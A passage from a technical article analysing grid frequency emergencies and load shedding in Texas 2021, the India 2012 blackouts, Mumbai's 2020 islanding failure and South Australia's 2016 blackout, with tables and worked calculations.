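|---|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 01:26 | 60.001 Hz | | |
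| 01:45 | 59.820 Hz | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 01:50 | 59.496 Hz | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 01:51 | Falls below 59.4 Hz | | |
| 01:54 | 59.304 Hz, the lowest point | | |
| 01:55 | 59.306 Hz | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW |
| 01:55 | Rises above 59.4 Hz | | |
| 01:57 | 59.689 Hz | | |
| 02:00 | Still rising | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW |
| 02:02 | Above 60 Hz | | |

The first order brought the frequency back to normal within six minutes, but power plants kept failing. The grid lost more than 1,500 MW of generation between 01:35 and 01:44, and then another 1,712 MW in five minutes. The second order, for 1,000 MW, was much too small to make up for these losses. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

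The University of Texas study *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) gives the lowest frequency as 59.302 Hz, the same as ERCOT's figure. Seven more generators tripped or cut their output between 01:57 and 02:01, removing 1,165 MW, but by then the load shedding outweighed the losses. At 02:09 the frequency was slightly high, at 60.094 Hz, and by 02:30 ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW of load.

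The respite was short. More plants failed during the day as demand rose, and by the evening manual load shedding had reached 20,000 MW.

### How much the relays disconnected

In 2021 ERCOT's rules set three stages of under-frequency load shedding. Separate rules set how long a generator had to stay connected at low frequency before its own protection could disconnect it. The two sets of limits overlap as follows:

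| Frequency falls to | Minimum load shed by relays, cumulative | Earliest time a generator may trip |
|---|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | None | After 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | After 9 minutes |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% | After 9 minutes |
| 58.5 Hz | 25% | After 9 minutes |
| 58.4 Hz | 25% | After 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | 25% | After 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | 25% | At once |

With demand near 61,600 MW, the first stage should have disconnected about 3,100 MW. FERC and NERC found that relays shed about 276 MW, while King and colleagues estimated about 200 MW on two to three dozen circuits, based on replies from five of the major utilities. These relays probably operated because of small measurement errors. The official frequency never fell to 59.3 Hz, but the relays had a tolerance of 0.01 Hz either way, and some utilities recorded values between 59.300 and 59.310 Hz.

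T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical*, a trade magazine article, gives a different account, in which the automatic scheme started at the lowest point and dropped about 6,500 MW over the next couple of minutes. Alrich (2021) repeated the figure in a blog post and credited the relays rather than the operators.

The federal chronology contradicts this. The 6,500 MW figure equals the sum of the orders for 3,000 MW at 01:50 and 3,500 MW at 01:55, and the inquiry records both as instructions from ERCOT to the utilities. Community Impact, a Texas news outlet, reported that Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive, had also described them as orders at a board meeting on 24 February. The figure does not fit the design of the automatic scheme either, because it is more than twice the size of the first stage and the frequency stayed 0.4 Hz above the threshold for the second. The magazine's author had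 checked ERCOT's frequency record against independent measurements, but a frequency trace does not show whether relays or operators opened the breakers.

Large industrial customers also sell ERCOT a reserve service that either a relay or an operator can trigger. The relay cuts their supply at once if the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. These customers provided about half of one class of reserve, an average of 1,259 MW in February 2021. ERCOT's operators called on them at 01:11, when the frequency was still close to 59.9 Hz. Demand fell by 423 MW over the next five minutes, and ERCOT still counted 391 MW of such customers as reserve.

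Any of these customers still connected when the frequency fell below 59.7 Hz, a few minutes before 01:50, would have tripped automatically. Adding all 391 MW to the 276 MW would bring the automatic total to less than 700 MW. These customers had agreed to be interrupted in return for payment, so their response counts as reserves, not as part of the load shedding that cut off households.

The small amount of load that the relays shed may still have mattered for a minute or two, because they shed it when frequency was lowest and much of the load that ERCOT had ordered off was still connected. Recorded demand fell by about 1,100 MW between 01:54 and 01:57, as frequency turned around, and the relays could account for up to a quarter of that drop. Operators' orders account for nearly all of the rest, and for the recovery that followed.

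### Why the operators had time

In the five minutes before 01:49, the frequency fell by about 0.3 Hz, or 0.001 Hz per second. Grid A's frequency in the earlier worked example falls about 240 times faster. Texas had plenty of inertia that night, and its generators failed one after another over many minutes, so operators could see and respond to the effect of each loss.

Even so, they were almost too late. ERCOT instructs transmission operators to cut load rather than opening breakers itself. Each transmission operator has a fixed share of the total and passes the instruction to the companies that choose the circuits. By 02:02 ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW off, but demand was only about 6,100 MW lower than at the first order. The full reduction took until about 02:15. A grid operator in this position has to order enough load shedding before the frequency shows how much is necessary, then wait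 several minutes to learn whether the amount was right.

It is an open question whether ERCOT should have acted sooner. Its own committee asked in the *TAC Emergency Conditions List* (2021) whether earlier load shedding could have kept the frequency above 59.4 Hz. After the frequency recovered from the first loss, ERCOT ordered nothing more for 19 minutes, although its reserves were still below the emergency level at 01:26.

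The reserve figure was also unreliable. At 01:49, when the frequency was 59.504 Hz and falling, the figure was 1,549 MW, higher than when ERCOT declared the emergency. Generators with usable reserves should already have been raising their output at such a low frequency, so part of that reserve probably did not exist. ERCOT calculates the figure from data sent by generating companies. The committee's working group asked for details of the calculation and considered whether ERCOT should base emergency decisions on more than this figure.

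Some automatic controls at power plants made matters worse. King and colleagues reported that frequency was the stated reason for outages at eight generating units, mostly coal-fired and totalling up to 1,800 MW, although no under-frequency relay should have tripped them. At some plants, equipment responding to the changing frequency made boiler and exhaust pressure rise rapidly, and safety devices then shut the plant down. Owners had also tuned some controls to score as highly as possible under the Texas standard for frequency response, and the ERCOT committee found that this had "very harmful impacts" on some generators during the emergency.

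### Would the relays have prevented a collapse?

The phrase "four minutes and 37 seconds from collapse" became the best-known description of that night. The figure is nine minutes minus the 4 minutes and 23 seconds that the frequency spent below 59.4 Hz. The rules required generators to stay connected for at least nine minutes below that frequency, so some could have stayed on longer. T&D World wrote that the rest of the generation would have tripped when the time ran out, but FERC and NERC put the amount at approximately 17,000 MW, a little over a quarter of what was running, and said a total blackout could have resulted.

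The generators' nine-minute limit started at 59.4 Hz, but automatic load shedding started only at 59.3 Hz. If the frequency had settled at 59.35 Hz, generators could have begun to trip before any relay disconnected customers. The frequency could also have stalled after the first stage of load shedding, too low for the generators but too high to trigger the second stage at 58.9 Hz.

If 17,000 MW had tripped together in this slow emergency, frequency would have started falling by about 1.5 to 2 Hz per second, far too fast for operators to do anything. This estimate comes from the formula for the initial rate of change of frequency, using the federal inquiry's figure of 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds for the energy stored in the spinning machines during the event.

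The relays alone would have had to cover the loss. Their three stages should shed at least 25% of load, or about 15,400 MW, which leaves a gap of 1,600 MW. If the remaining demand fell by 2% for each hertz, as in the earlier calculations, the frequency would have had to drop another 1.7 Hz, to about 57.6 Hz, to close that gap. At that level the rules let generators trip after two seconds. Because the gap is small, shedding more load than required might have saved the grid, but the calculation gives little reason for confidence.

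In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions* (Magness, 2021), his written answers to a U.S. House committee, Magness similarly said it was not clear that the automatic system would have protected the grid from further collapse under such stressed conditions. He had a reason to stress the operators' role, since he was defending their decisions, but the federal inquiry was just as cautious. It considered the case where a large power plant failed while reserves were low, and the automatic system's first stage operated on top of the manual load shedding. High voltage or an overshoot in frequency could then have tripped more generators. The inquiry concluded that only a detailed dynamic simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

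Without any manual load shedding, the frequency would probably have fallen below 59.3 Hz before 02:00, and the first stage of relays might have halted the fall for a while. But the relays could not have kept the grid running through the day. Peak demand without any disconnections would have been about 76,800 MW, and operators had to disconnect 20,000 MW, or 26% of it. That is slightly more than the relays were required to cover in total, so shedding it automatically would have left nothing for a further emergency. The operators' orders therefore count as a rescue. The relays hardly operated that night, so there is almost no evidence about whether they would have worked.

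ERCOT changed the scheme anyway. In May 2021, it proposed adding "anti-stall" load shedding at 59.5 Hz, above the level at which the generators' time limit starts (ERCOT, 2021). By the time of ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2022), each transmission operator could choose whether to take part. Another change replaced the three stages with five of 5% each (ERCOT, *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions*, 2024). According to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2023), some steam turbines had become unstable on 15 February when the frequency rose quickly back to 60 Hz. Smaller stages should make such a rise less abrupt.

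### How reserved circuits prolonged the outages

Keeping the relays ready made the outages longer for some customers. Utilities normally spread a long shortage by rotating outages among groups of circuits. Under ERCOT's rules at the time, they were not supposed to manually disconnect circuits with under-frequency relays during the highest stage of emergency, because a relay can't reduce demand by tripping a circuit that is already off. Utilities also had to spare circuits that served hospitals, police stations and other critical users, so almost all of the cuts had to come from the remaining circuits.

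For example, suppose a utility has 100 equal circuits, of which 44 have relays, 25 serve critical users and 31 are ordinary, and 26 circuits must be off at any time. If only the ordinary circuits take turns, each is off for about 20 hours a day. If the relay circuits take turns too, each of the 75 circuits is off for about 8 hours a day.

The numbers of critical and ordinary circuits here are invented, but the share with relays is realistic. NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* reported that circuits with relays made up as much as 60% of the remaining load at several transmission operators, when the requirement was 25%. In the example they are 44 of the 74 circuits still connected, or 59%. Each time a utility disconnected an ordinary circuit, circuits with relays became a larger share of the remaining load. Exceeding the requirement also made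 frequency more likely to overshoot if the relays operated.

Some utilities ran out of other circuits to disconnect and received permission to disconnect some of those with relays. King and colleagues counted more than 1,000 such circuits, and possibly more than 2,000, among those that utilities disconnected by hand. The additional circuits helped but did not restore normal rotation. Magness, as reported by S&P Global (2021), said utilities could rotate outages in a 2011 winter emergency because they had to shed at most 4,000 MW for 7.5 hours, whereas the 2021 load shedding lasted 70.5 hours.

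The choice of circuits also affected the supply of power. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the federal inquiry surveyed had no protection from manual load shedding, so utilities cut power to some of the equipment that supplied fuel to power plants. The inquiry found that this contributed to the decline in gas production but could not determine by how much. Oncor, a large Texas utility, began the event with 35 gas facilities on its list of sites to keep connected and added 168 before the end. Some owners of backup generators had contracts with ERCOT to supply power in an emergency but could not do so because their utility had switched off their circuit.

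ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2021) described Oncor's proposal to let utilities disconnect relay circuits by hand as long as enough remained to meet the 25% requirement. This would spread the outages over more customers and reduce the risk of shedding too much load if the relays operated. Regulators approved the companion rule, ERCOT's *NOGRR233* (2021), in December 2021, in time for most of the following winter. A later revision, described in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024), allowed the practice only when grid conditions warrant it and required utilities to shed load manually without delay once ERCOT orders it.

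## India 2012 and Mumbai 2020: planned islands that held and planned islands that failed

Texas came within minutes of relying on its relays to save the grid. India did rely on them on 30 and 31 July 2012, but they shed so little load that the grid across the north of the country collapsed on both days. A few small areas kept their supply, some because they had separated with their own power stations and others because they happened to stay attached to a neighbouring grid. Mumbai has had a scheme for deliberately separating from the wider grid since 1981, but it did not keep the city running on 12 October 2020.

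### How an islanding scheme works

An islanding scheme first needs a trigger. The simplest is a frequency threshold below the last stage of load shedding. After the 2012 blackouts, the Indian government's Enquiry Committee (2012) suggested two such thresholds. At 47.9 Hz, relays would form islands containing several power stations, and at 47.7 Hz they would break these into smaller islands with one station each. A trigger based on the rate of change of frequency acts sooner but is less reliable. Engineers can also base the trigger on the power flow on the lines into the area. If a city that normally imports power suddenly starts exporting it, the grid outside is probably in trouble.

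Next, the breakers on every line across the boundary have to open. If one line stays closed, the area is still connected to the failing grid and will probably collapse with it, so a good boundary crosses few lines.

The area now depends on its own generation. Suppose a city is using 1,000 MW while its power stations produce 700 MW, and the stations have a rating of 800 MVA and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. When the lines open, the city loses 300 MW of imports, and its frequency falls at (300 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 800) = 2.3 Hz per second. If the scheme separated the city at 47.9 Hz, the frequency would reach the generators' 47.5 Hz limit in 0.17 seconds, barely longer than a relay and its breaker need to disconnect a block of customers.

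The island's own frequency relays would therefore act too late. The signal that opens the boundary lines also has to open feeders carrying about 300 MW, a step Indian engineers call load trimming. The right amount changes through the day with the city's imports, so the operator or an automatic calculation has to keep it up to date.

A generation surplus is easier to handle than a shortage, because governors can reduce the output of the island's generators. The Enquiry Committee recommended designing islands to be more likely to have too much generation than too little. Governors also have to adjust output to match every later change in demand, for hours if necessary, until operators can reconnect the island.

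The smallest island is a single power station that disconnects from the grid and supplies only its own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers call this running on house load. The station supplies no customers, but it can return to service much sooner than one that has shut down.

### The load shedding that India was counting on

In July 2012 four of India's five regional grids were synchronized. The monsoon had failed in the north, demand was high, and the northern grid was importing about 5,700 MW. Only one main circuit from the west was in service, because engineers had switched off the other for an upgrade. At 02:33 on 30 July heavy load at low voltage triggered a distance relay designed to detect faults, and the relay opened the remaining circuit. The power shifted to a much longer route through eastern India, the northern generators lost synchronism with the rest, and within four seconds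 relays had opened all the alternating-current links.

The Enquiry Committee put the lost imports at about 5,800 MW. The grid operator's *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012) gave a maximum of 4,367 MW, because about 1,400 MW of the imports came over direct-current links, which the loss of synchronism did not disconnect. The lower figure is more convincing for the first few seconds.

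The load-shedding plan should have been more than enough to cover either loss. Relays in the north were supposed to shed 4,000 MW in three stages as the frequency fell, and another 6,000 MW if it fell quickly. The committee concluded that "practically there was no load relief from these schemes". The frequency dropped below 47.5 Hz within 6.5 seconds of the separation, and generators began to disconnect.

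The following afternoon the same line tripped in the same way. This time the northern, eastern and north-eastern grids separated from the western grid together. Southern India, which was connected to the others only by direct-current links, lost part of its supply when the eastern grid collapsed.

| | North, 30 July | North, east and north-east, 31 July | South, 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand beforehand | 38,300 MW | 48,400 MW | About 30,000 MW |
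| Supply lost | 4,400–5,800 MW | About 3,000 MW | About 2,000 MW |
| Load that relays could shed, on paper | 10,000 MW | 11,600 MW | Not stated |
| Load shed | Practically none | Inadequate | About 984 MW |
| Frequency | Below 47.5 Hz in 6.5 seconds | 48.12 Hz for about a minute | Lowest reading 48.88 Hz |
| Outcome | Collapse | Collapse | Survived |

The committee believed that the northern grid could have survived on 30 July if the relays had worked. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If the grid lost 4,367 MW, the operator's figure, the three frequency stages would have covered 4,000 MW, and a further drop of about half a hertz would have reduced demand enough to cover the rest. If the loss was 5,800 MW, those stages would have fallen 1,800 MW short, and the grid would also have needed some of the rate-of-change shedding. Neither calculation accounts for the loss of synchronism developing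 inside the northern grid, which shedding might not have cured. The committee's only simulation used a simplified two-machine model, and it said that specific answers about the collapse would need a detailed model.

The case is stronger for 31 July, when the frequency stopped falling at 48.12 Hz. By the 2% rule from the earlier sections, the lower frequency would have reduced demand by about 1,700 MW. Generators or load shedding must have covered the remaining 1,300 MW of the gap. The committee found no evidence that governors had raised output, so the relays probably shed about a tenth of what they were supposed to. Shedding another 1,700 MW would have brought the frequency back to where it started. Instead the grid stayed at 48.12 Hz until, the committee thought, a generator tripped and set off a cascade.

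The committee did not work out how many relays were missing, disabled or wrongly set. It blamed lax enforcement, saying that the authorities had concentrated on states that drew more power than scheduled and that nobody had taken violations of the security rules seriously. According to CERC's *Record of Proceedings*, from a hearing at the central electricity regulator, the petitioner also attributed the inadequate load relief to members of the northern grid that had not complied with the grid code. The relays did shed load in the south, which suggests that the method itself was sound.

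Incentives probably contributed. A state utility that leaves its relays out of service spares its own customers and still benefits if other states shed load. If most utilities do this, little of the planned load shedding will happen, and the regional operator may not find out until it needs the relays.

### The areas that kept their supply

The two official reports name the following areas but rarely explain whether a designed scheme or chance saved each one, so the last column gives the evidence.

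| Area | Day | Size | How it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badarpur power station and part of Delhi | 30 July | About 250 MW | As an island; origin not recorded |
| Narora nuclear station | 30 July | Two units of about 150 MW | Isolated at 47.7 Hz, which points to a designed trigger |
| Bhinmal, Rajasthan | 30 July | About 100 MW | By chance, on a line from the western grid |
| Sahupuri, Uttar Pradesh | 30 July | About 170 MW | By chance, on a line that was already supplying it from the east alone |
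| Narora, three gas power stations and part of Delhi | 31 July | Not recorded | Islands or house load; origin not recorded |
| Kolkata, area of the utility CESC | 31 July | Not recorded | As an island with the utility's own power stations |
| Bokaro Steel; Sterlite and the Ib power station | 31 July | Not recorded | As islands around large industrial sites |
| Part of upper Assam | 31 July | About 40 MW | As an island around one power station |

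The record is uncertain. For example, one part of the Enquiry Committee's report describes Narora as supplying only itself on 30 July, while another describes it as feeding two nearby substations. The areas that survived that night made up at most about 2% of northern demand.

Gwalior was unlucky on 31 July. Lines around the city opened in a way that cut it off from the western grid, to which it belonged, and left it attached to the northern grid shortly before the northern grid collapsed. The western grid survived on both days, with help from generators that tripped on high frequency.

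The islands helped the recovery more than their size suggests. Coal-fired power stations need electricity from outside to restart, and on 30 July half of the 26 northern stations in the committee's table waited more than three hours for it. On 31 July, the surviving station in Assam was sending start-up power to another station about 11 minutes after the collapse. CESC was supplying the railway at Howrah within 40 minutes and later helped restart power stations elsewhere in West Bengal, according to the operator's report.

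An island can fail hours after it forms. The one at Badarpur lasted almost four and a half hours, until 06:58, and its collapse also shut down a gas power station at Faridabad that operators had reconnected an hour earlier. Badarpur did not have a unit back on the grid until 10:25.

An attempt to restart the Delhi Metro on 31 July showed how little disturbance a small grid can tolerate. Operators started two 30 MW gas turbines and connected the metro's feeders along with others. Each train draws about 2 MW, so ten accelerating together use about a third of the turbines' combined capacity. Within minutes the load was fluctuating widely, the frequency fell to 47.4 Hz, and the turbines tripped. The committee advised the metro to connect its trains gradually, in coordination with the power station.

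It also proposed four islands in Delhi and others for the railway between Delhi and Mughal Sarai. The metro needed only 50 MW for half an hour, supplied at seven points, to bring every train to a station. This mattered most for the ten or so trains in tunnels at any given time, where batteries ran the lights and fans for only about half an hour.

### Mumbai's scheme before 2020

The 2012 blackouts did not test Mumbai's islanding scheme because the city lies in the western grid. Tata Power, which generates electricity for the city, set up the scheme in 1981, according to Power Line's *Tripping Up* (2020). If the regional or national grid had a major failure, the city would separate and run on its own power stations. Power Line's *Discoms to study feasibility of Mumbai to develop an emergency grid* (2020) described the scheme as helping Mumbai avoid power cuts.

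Two committees had warned about the scheme. After an earlier partial disturbance in the city, a committee chaired by S. A. Khaparde of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay called for an in-depth study of islanding and load trimming. The state's electricity regulator, MERC (2022), has since put the committee's interim report online. In March 2018, as Free Press Journal reported, the committee that coordinates the western grid pointed out that power stations inside the city could supply only 1,877 MW of a peak demand of almost 3,825 MW, and urged a review of the scheme.

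At that peak, with every local power station at full output, the scheme would have had to shed 1,948 MW, or 51% of the city's load. With a 500 MW station out of service, the share would have been 64%. If the local machines had an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a total rating of about 2,200 MVA, the frequency would fall at about 5.5 Hz per second after separation, from 50 to 47.5 Hz in less than half a second. Shedding load in steps would be too slow, so the scheme could work at peak only by disconnecting about half the city's load at the moment of separation.

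### What happened on 12 October 2020

Mumbai receives much of its imported power through a substation at Kalwa owned by the state transmission company, MSETCL. Four 400-kilovolt lines feed it, and one of them, from Pune, had been out of service since 10 October. On the morning of 12 October, MSETCL's 400-kilovolt system at Kalwa tripped, and the city lost its supply despite the islanding scheme.

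Power returned to the trains at 11:52, but not to the whole metropolitan region until 01:00 the next morning, according to the government's reply to a question in parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2021).

Tata Power (2020) attributed the blackout to cascading trips on MSETCL's lines and substations. In an order that Free Press Journal quoted, the regulator held that the long outage could have been avoided if the city's grid had survived after the scheme operated, and if Tata Power had brought its hydroelectric and thermal units into service without delay. The two accounts are compatible, since MSETCL's trips explain why Mumbai needed the scheme and the regulator's criticism concerns why the city stayed dark for so long.

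The regulator's order implies that the islanding scheme separated the city and that the island then collapsed, while Power Line reported only that the islanding system failed. If the regulator is right, the relays and breakers probably worked, and the island failed because it had too little generation for the load it kept.

The regulator also found that the generating companies, the transmission companies and the state control centre had known since the early hours that the loss of 400-kilovolt lines had left the city in a critical position. Hydroelectric units can usually start within minutes. With several hours' warning, operators could have started more local generators or set the scheme to shed more load.

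The shortage of local generation had developed over many years. A state technical committee under B. G. Fernandes, also of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, described falling generation inside the city and rising demand, Free Press Journal reported. The newspaper also carried an estimate that Tata Power's plants and the Dahanu power station could meet only 40% of demand, compared with the 50% in the 2018 warning.

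After the blackout, the state energy minister told generators and distributors to study either replacing the islanding system with an emergency grid or widening the island to cover more of the metropolitan region. The regulator ordered a further review of the balance between load and generation. By February 2021 a committee of the Central Electricity Authority, the national technical body, had recommended improving the Mumbai scheme and making a separate one at Uran, across the harbour, "serviceable at the earliest". The Uran scheme therefore already existed but could not be used when Mumbai needed it.

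### Why islanding plans go out of date

An island needs enough running generation for the load it keeps, a way to drop excess load immediately, governors that respond, and a boundary that opens completely. Each of these can deteriorate without anyone noticing, because the scheme does nothing on an ordinary day.

Growth in demand alone can unbalance an island. If generation initially matches demand and stays the same while demand rises by 3% a year, the island has to shed about a quarter of its load after 10 years and about half after 23. Better links to the outside can speed this up, because imports may be cheaper than running old power stations in a city, and a station that is switched off supplies no power to the island when it forms.

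The balance also changes with the season and the hour. The Enquiry Committee noted that hydroelectric stations with little water storage produce almost nothing at off-peak times in the dry season, so an island built around them might work in the evening and fail at night. It recommended reviewing every island each season, including any network changes. An island could stay connected to the rest of the grid if a new line crosses its boundary and nobody adds that line to the scheme.

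For several years before 2012, India's grid code had required generators to run with their governors active, yet the committee saw no sign of governor action on either day. Operators also need up-to-date measurements to know how much load to cut, and before the first collapse the northern control centre was receiving none from 91 of the 426 stations connected to its monitoring system.

A review can show that an island has become too large for its generation, but fixing this requires new power stations or a smaller island. Widening Mumbai's island, as proposed, would help only if the added area brought more generation than load. The Enquiry Committee's second stage would instead create smaller islands, with each power station supplying a preselected group of customers. Much of a city would lose power, but hospitals and railways could stay on, and the surviving stations could restart the others.

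## South Australia 2016 and 2018: a total blackout and a separation survived

South Australia depends, as Mumbai does, on a few lines from a larger grid. The most important is the Heywood interconnector, a pair of high-voltage circuits to neighbouring Victoria. It disconnected suddenly on 28 September 2016 and again on 25 August 2018. In 2016 the whole state, about 850,000 customers, lost power roughly half a second later. In 2018 the state's relays shed no load.

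The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the eastern Australian grid, wrote both official reports, so it was reviewing its own decisions as well as those of others. The national energy regulator, the AER, later found that AEMO had breached none of its core obligations over the 2016 blackout but had failed to comply with five clauses of the rules. The AER investigated the events just before the blackout separately, and some of those issues went to court.

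### Six voltage dips in 88 seconds

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, customers in South Australia were drawing 1,826 MW. According to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas-fired generators 330 MW and imports 613 MW, of which about 500 MW came through the Heywood interconnector. Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h then damaged three 275-kilovolt transmission lines.

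Each short circuit lowered the voltage until relays disconnected the line. The relays worked correctly each time, within 80 to 120 milliseconds, but the short circuits came in quick succession. The voltages below are for Davenport, a substation north of Adelaide.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Fault on a feeder in Adelaide; voltage dips to 85% of normal |
| 16:17:33 | First transmission line fails; 60% |
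| 16:17:59 | Fault on a second line, which reconnects; 40% |
| 16:18:08 | Second line fails again and stays open; 40%. Five wind farms begin to cut their output |
| 16:18:13 | Fault on a third line; 40% |
| 16:18:14 | Third line reconnects while the fault is still there, then opens for good; 40% |
| 16:18:15.1 | Four more wind farms cut their output |
| 16:18:15.8 | Heywood interconnector opens |
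| 16:18:16 | The state loses all supply |

Modern wind turbines have a ride-through mode that suspends normal operation during a voltage dip, keeps the turbine connected and restores its output once the voltage recovers. The turbines handled each dip correctly, but most of those north of Adelaide also had a limit on how many dips they would ride through in a given period. Once they exceeded it, they disconnected, stopped or reduced their output. Manufacturers had included the limit to protect the tower and drive train from repeated stress and to let the resistors that absorb surplus energy during a dip cool down.

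| Wind farms | Dips allowed within two minutes | Lasting loss of output | Limit after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements Gap, Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff | 2 | 198 MW | 6 at some, 15–19 at others |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 194 MW | 20 |
| Mt Millar | No fixed number, but output drops to zero in each dip and recovers slowly | 65 MW | Owner investigating a change |
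| Waterloo, Canunda, Lake Bonney 2 and 3 | 10 | None | Unchanged |

The state lost 456 MW of wind generation in less than seven seconds. Strong winds, which make turbines shut down to avoid damage, accounted for only about 35 MW of this, and AEMO concluded that the variability of wind power was not a material factor.

### The link to Victoria

Power from Victoria immediately replaced the lost generation, and the flow through Heywood rose to about 890 MW. The two circuits were limited by stability rather than overheating, since each could carry 750 megavolt-amperes for 15 minutes and together they were carrying 1,060. As a line carries more power, the alternating voltages at its two ends move further out of step. Once the gap exceeds about a quarter of a cycle, widening it further reduces the power that gets through and pulls the voltage down.

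South Australia passed that point at about 16:18:15.2. Its generators began to slow relative to Victoria's, the voltage collapsed across the whole state, and 0.6 seconds later relays that detect loss of synchronism opened both circuits. AEMO judged this the right action, and the grid in Victoria recovered.

### Why the relays ran out of time

South Australia now had to cover a shortage of about 900 MW by itself. In the formula for the rate of change of frequency, the inertia constant multiplied by the system rating is the energy stored in the rotors, and AEMO put this at about 3,000 megawatt-seconds (MWs) for the five gas-fired units then running. The formula gives

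(900 × 50) / (2 × 3,000) = 7.5 Hz per second.

AEMO itself estimated that the frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second. The collapsing voltage had probably reduced customers' demand, which would explain a slower fall. The frequency recordings are also doubtful for those few tenths of a second. Several show a dip below 48 Hz, a rebound to 49.2 Hz and then the final fall, but AEMO was unsure whether the grid had behaved that way.

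Load shedding in the state starts at 49 Hz, and the last relays are set at 47.5 Hz. Generators do not have to stay connected below 47 Hz. At 6 Hz per second, the frequency falls from 49 to 47 Hz in a third of a second, while each relay and its breaker take 150 to 250 milliseconds to disconnect customers. At that rate, the slowest equipment cannot act before generators may trip if it is set below 48.5 Hz, and neither can the fastest if it is set below 47.9 Hz.

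At 3 Hz per second, the frequency takes 167 milliseconds to fall from the last threshold to 47 Hz, just enough for the fastest breakers. At 4 Hz per second it takes 125 milliseconds, which is too short for even those. The calculation leaves out how much the earlier stages slow the fall, but it agrees well with AEMO's simulations, in which load shedding could arrest the fall with high confidence at up to 3 Hz per second and had very little chance above 4.

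Heywood had opened three earlier times because South Australia suddenly lost generation. As a further check, the table applies the formula to AEMO's figures for all four events.

| Date | Peak flow through Heywood | Energy stored in rotors | Initial fall by the formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 950 MW | 10,693 MWs | 2.2 Hz per second | Load shedding held; 1,130 MW of supply interrupted |
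| 8 March 2004 | 825 MW | 7,617 MWs | 2.7 Hz per second | Load shedding held; 650 MW interrupted |
| 14 March 2005 | 900 MW | 11,127 MWs | 2.0 Hz per second | Load shedding held; 580 MW interrupted |
| 28 September 2016 | 890 MW | 3,000 MWs | 7.4 Hz per second | Total blackout |

The shortage was about the same size each time, but by 2016 the state had far fewer heavy machines running because wind farms and imports had replaced coal and gas power stations.

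The distribution company's records show that relays covering about 932 MW of the 1,150 MW of available load were activated. Most of the breakers probably opened too late, but the data has only one reading every four seconds, which is too few to confirm this. Quicker relays might not have prevented the blackout anyway. AEMO calculated that even if the relays had disconnected 60% of load in time, the remaining 800 MW or so might have been too much for the generators still running. A much faster scheme that acted after the separation also failed in AEMO's simulations, mainly because disconnecting so much load made the voltage too high.

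Load shedding therefore failed to save the state, but it did not cause the collapse. The wind farms' dip limit made the outcome worse. When AEMO simulated the storm damage without the lasting loss of wind output, South Australia stayed connected and stable, even after losing a fourth line and another 200 MW of wind power. AEMO could not rule out a later blackout from the storm, but knew of no damage that would have caused one.

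### A limit missing from the operator's models

AEMO did not know that the dip limit existed. Before a wind farm connects to the grid, its owner supplies a computer model, which AEMO uses to simulate the most severe faults, usually those with the lowest voltage and the longest duration. None of the models for the affected wind farms included the limit, so in simulations these wind farms would have stayed connected however many dips occurred.

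Later checks were unlikely to reveal the omission. Engineers rarely create a short circuit on a live grid to test a power station, because it endangers the supply. Instead, they compare the model with recordings of faults that happen by chance. The comparison can reveal a hidden limit only if enough faults occur close together, and nobody had reported such a case to AEMO.

The energy company AGL replied that its wind farms had performed in line with their design, licences and the official performance standards. AEMO acknowledged that no specific minimum requirement in the standards would have prevented the loss of output. But the AER took several owners, including AGL, to the Federal Court over the protection settings, and the court found that they had breached the national rules and imposed penalties.

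The gap in the models also affected how AEMO ran the grid on ordinary days. AEMO had kept enough spare capacity on Heywood to cover the sudden loss of 260 MW of generation in the state, the largest group of wind farms behind a single line. The actual loss was 75% larger. AEMO also compared its models with the recordings and found many small differences in how quickly wind farms regained their output after a fault. After correcting these, it found that some import levels it would previously have allowed were potentially insecure.

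### What changed after the blackout

The wind farm owners told AEMO that they could raise the limits on the number of voltage dips to some extent without shortening the life of the turbines, and most did so within months. From 3 October 2016 until the owners had finished, AEMO capped the output of the affected wind farms and planned for losing them all at once. On 3 March 2017, three severe short circuits hit the state's grid within two seconds. The five wind farms that had previously tolerated only two voltage dips stayed connected, and AEMO thought that some or all of their turbines would probably have tripped under the old limits.

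Some wind farms can now ride through up to six voltage dips in two minutes, the same number that occurred in 2016, so their margin is still narrow.

AEMO also required a minimum number of synchronous generators, the conventional kind whose rotors provide inertia. It limited imports so that losing Heywood alone would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. With 3,000 MWs of stored energy, the formula gives a maximum flow of 360 MW. But the limit does not cover the 2016 sequence, in which the state lost generation first and then the link. If a flow of 360 MW had risen by 456 MW before the link opened, the frequency would still have fallen at 6.8 Hz per second.

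AEMO therefore recommended studying a special protection scheme to keep the Heywood link from opening. Ordinary load-shedding relays cannot do this because they wait for frequency to fall to 49 Hz, and the rest of the eastern grid held South Australia's frequency above that threshold until the separation. The new scheme would disconnect customers immediately when it detected a sudden, excessive flow on the link. In AEMO's simulations, the scheme could prevent the separation if it acted within about 100 milliseconds.

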